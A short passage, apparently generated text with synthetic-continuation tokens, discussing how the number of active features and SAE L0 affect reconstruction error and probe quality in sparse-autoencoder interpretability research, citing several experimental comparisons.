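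The closest experiments are Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests at varying d/m and Vompa's simulations of linear readouts, and both use artificial activations. No comparable curve seems to exist yet for a feature planted in a language model.

Observational results from real models are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the ones a large SAE also reconstructs badly. Those tokens may have more active features, or they may contain more of the nonlinear remainder. Comparing SAEs with different L0 values doesn't show the effect of more active features either, because L0 measures how many directions the SAE may use, rather than how many features are active in the model. More active features should make detection harder, but a higher L0 lets the SAE keep more of what the activation contains. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse probes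 from an SAE with 262,144 directions and an L0 of 259 than from one with 16,384 directions and an L0 of 408, and they cite earlier work in which a higher L0 improved probes.
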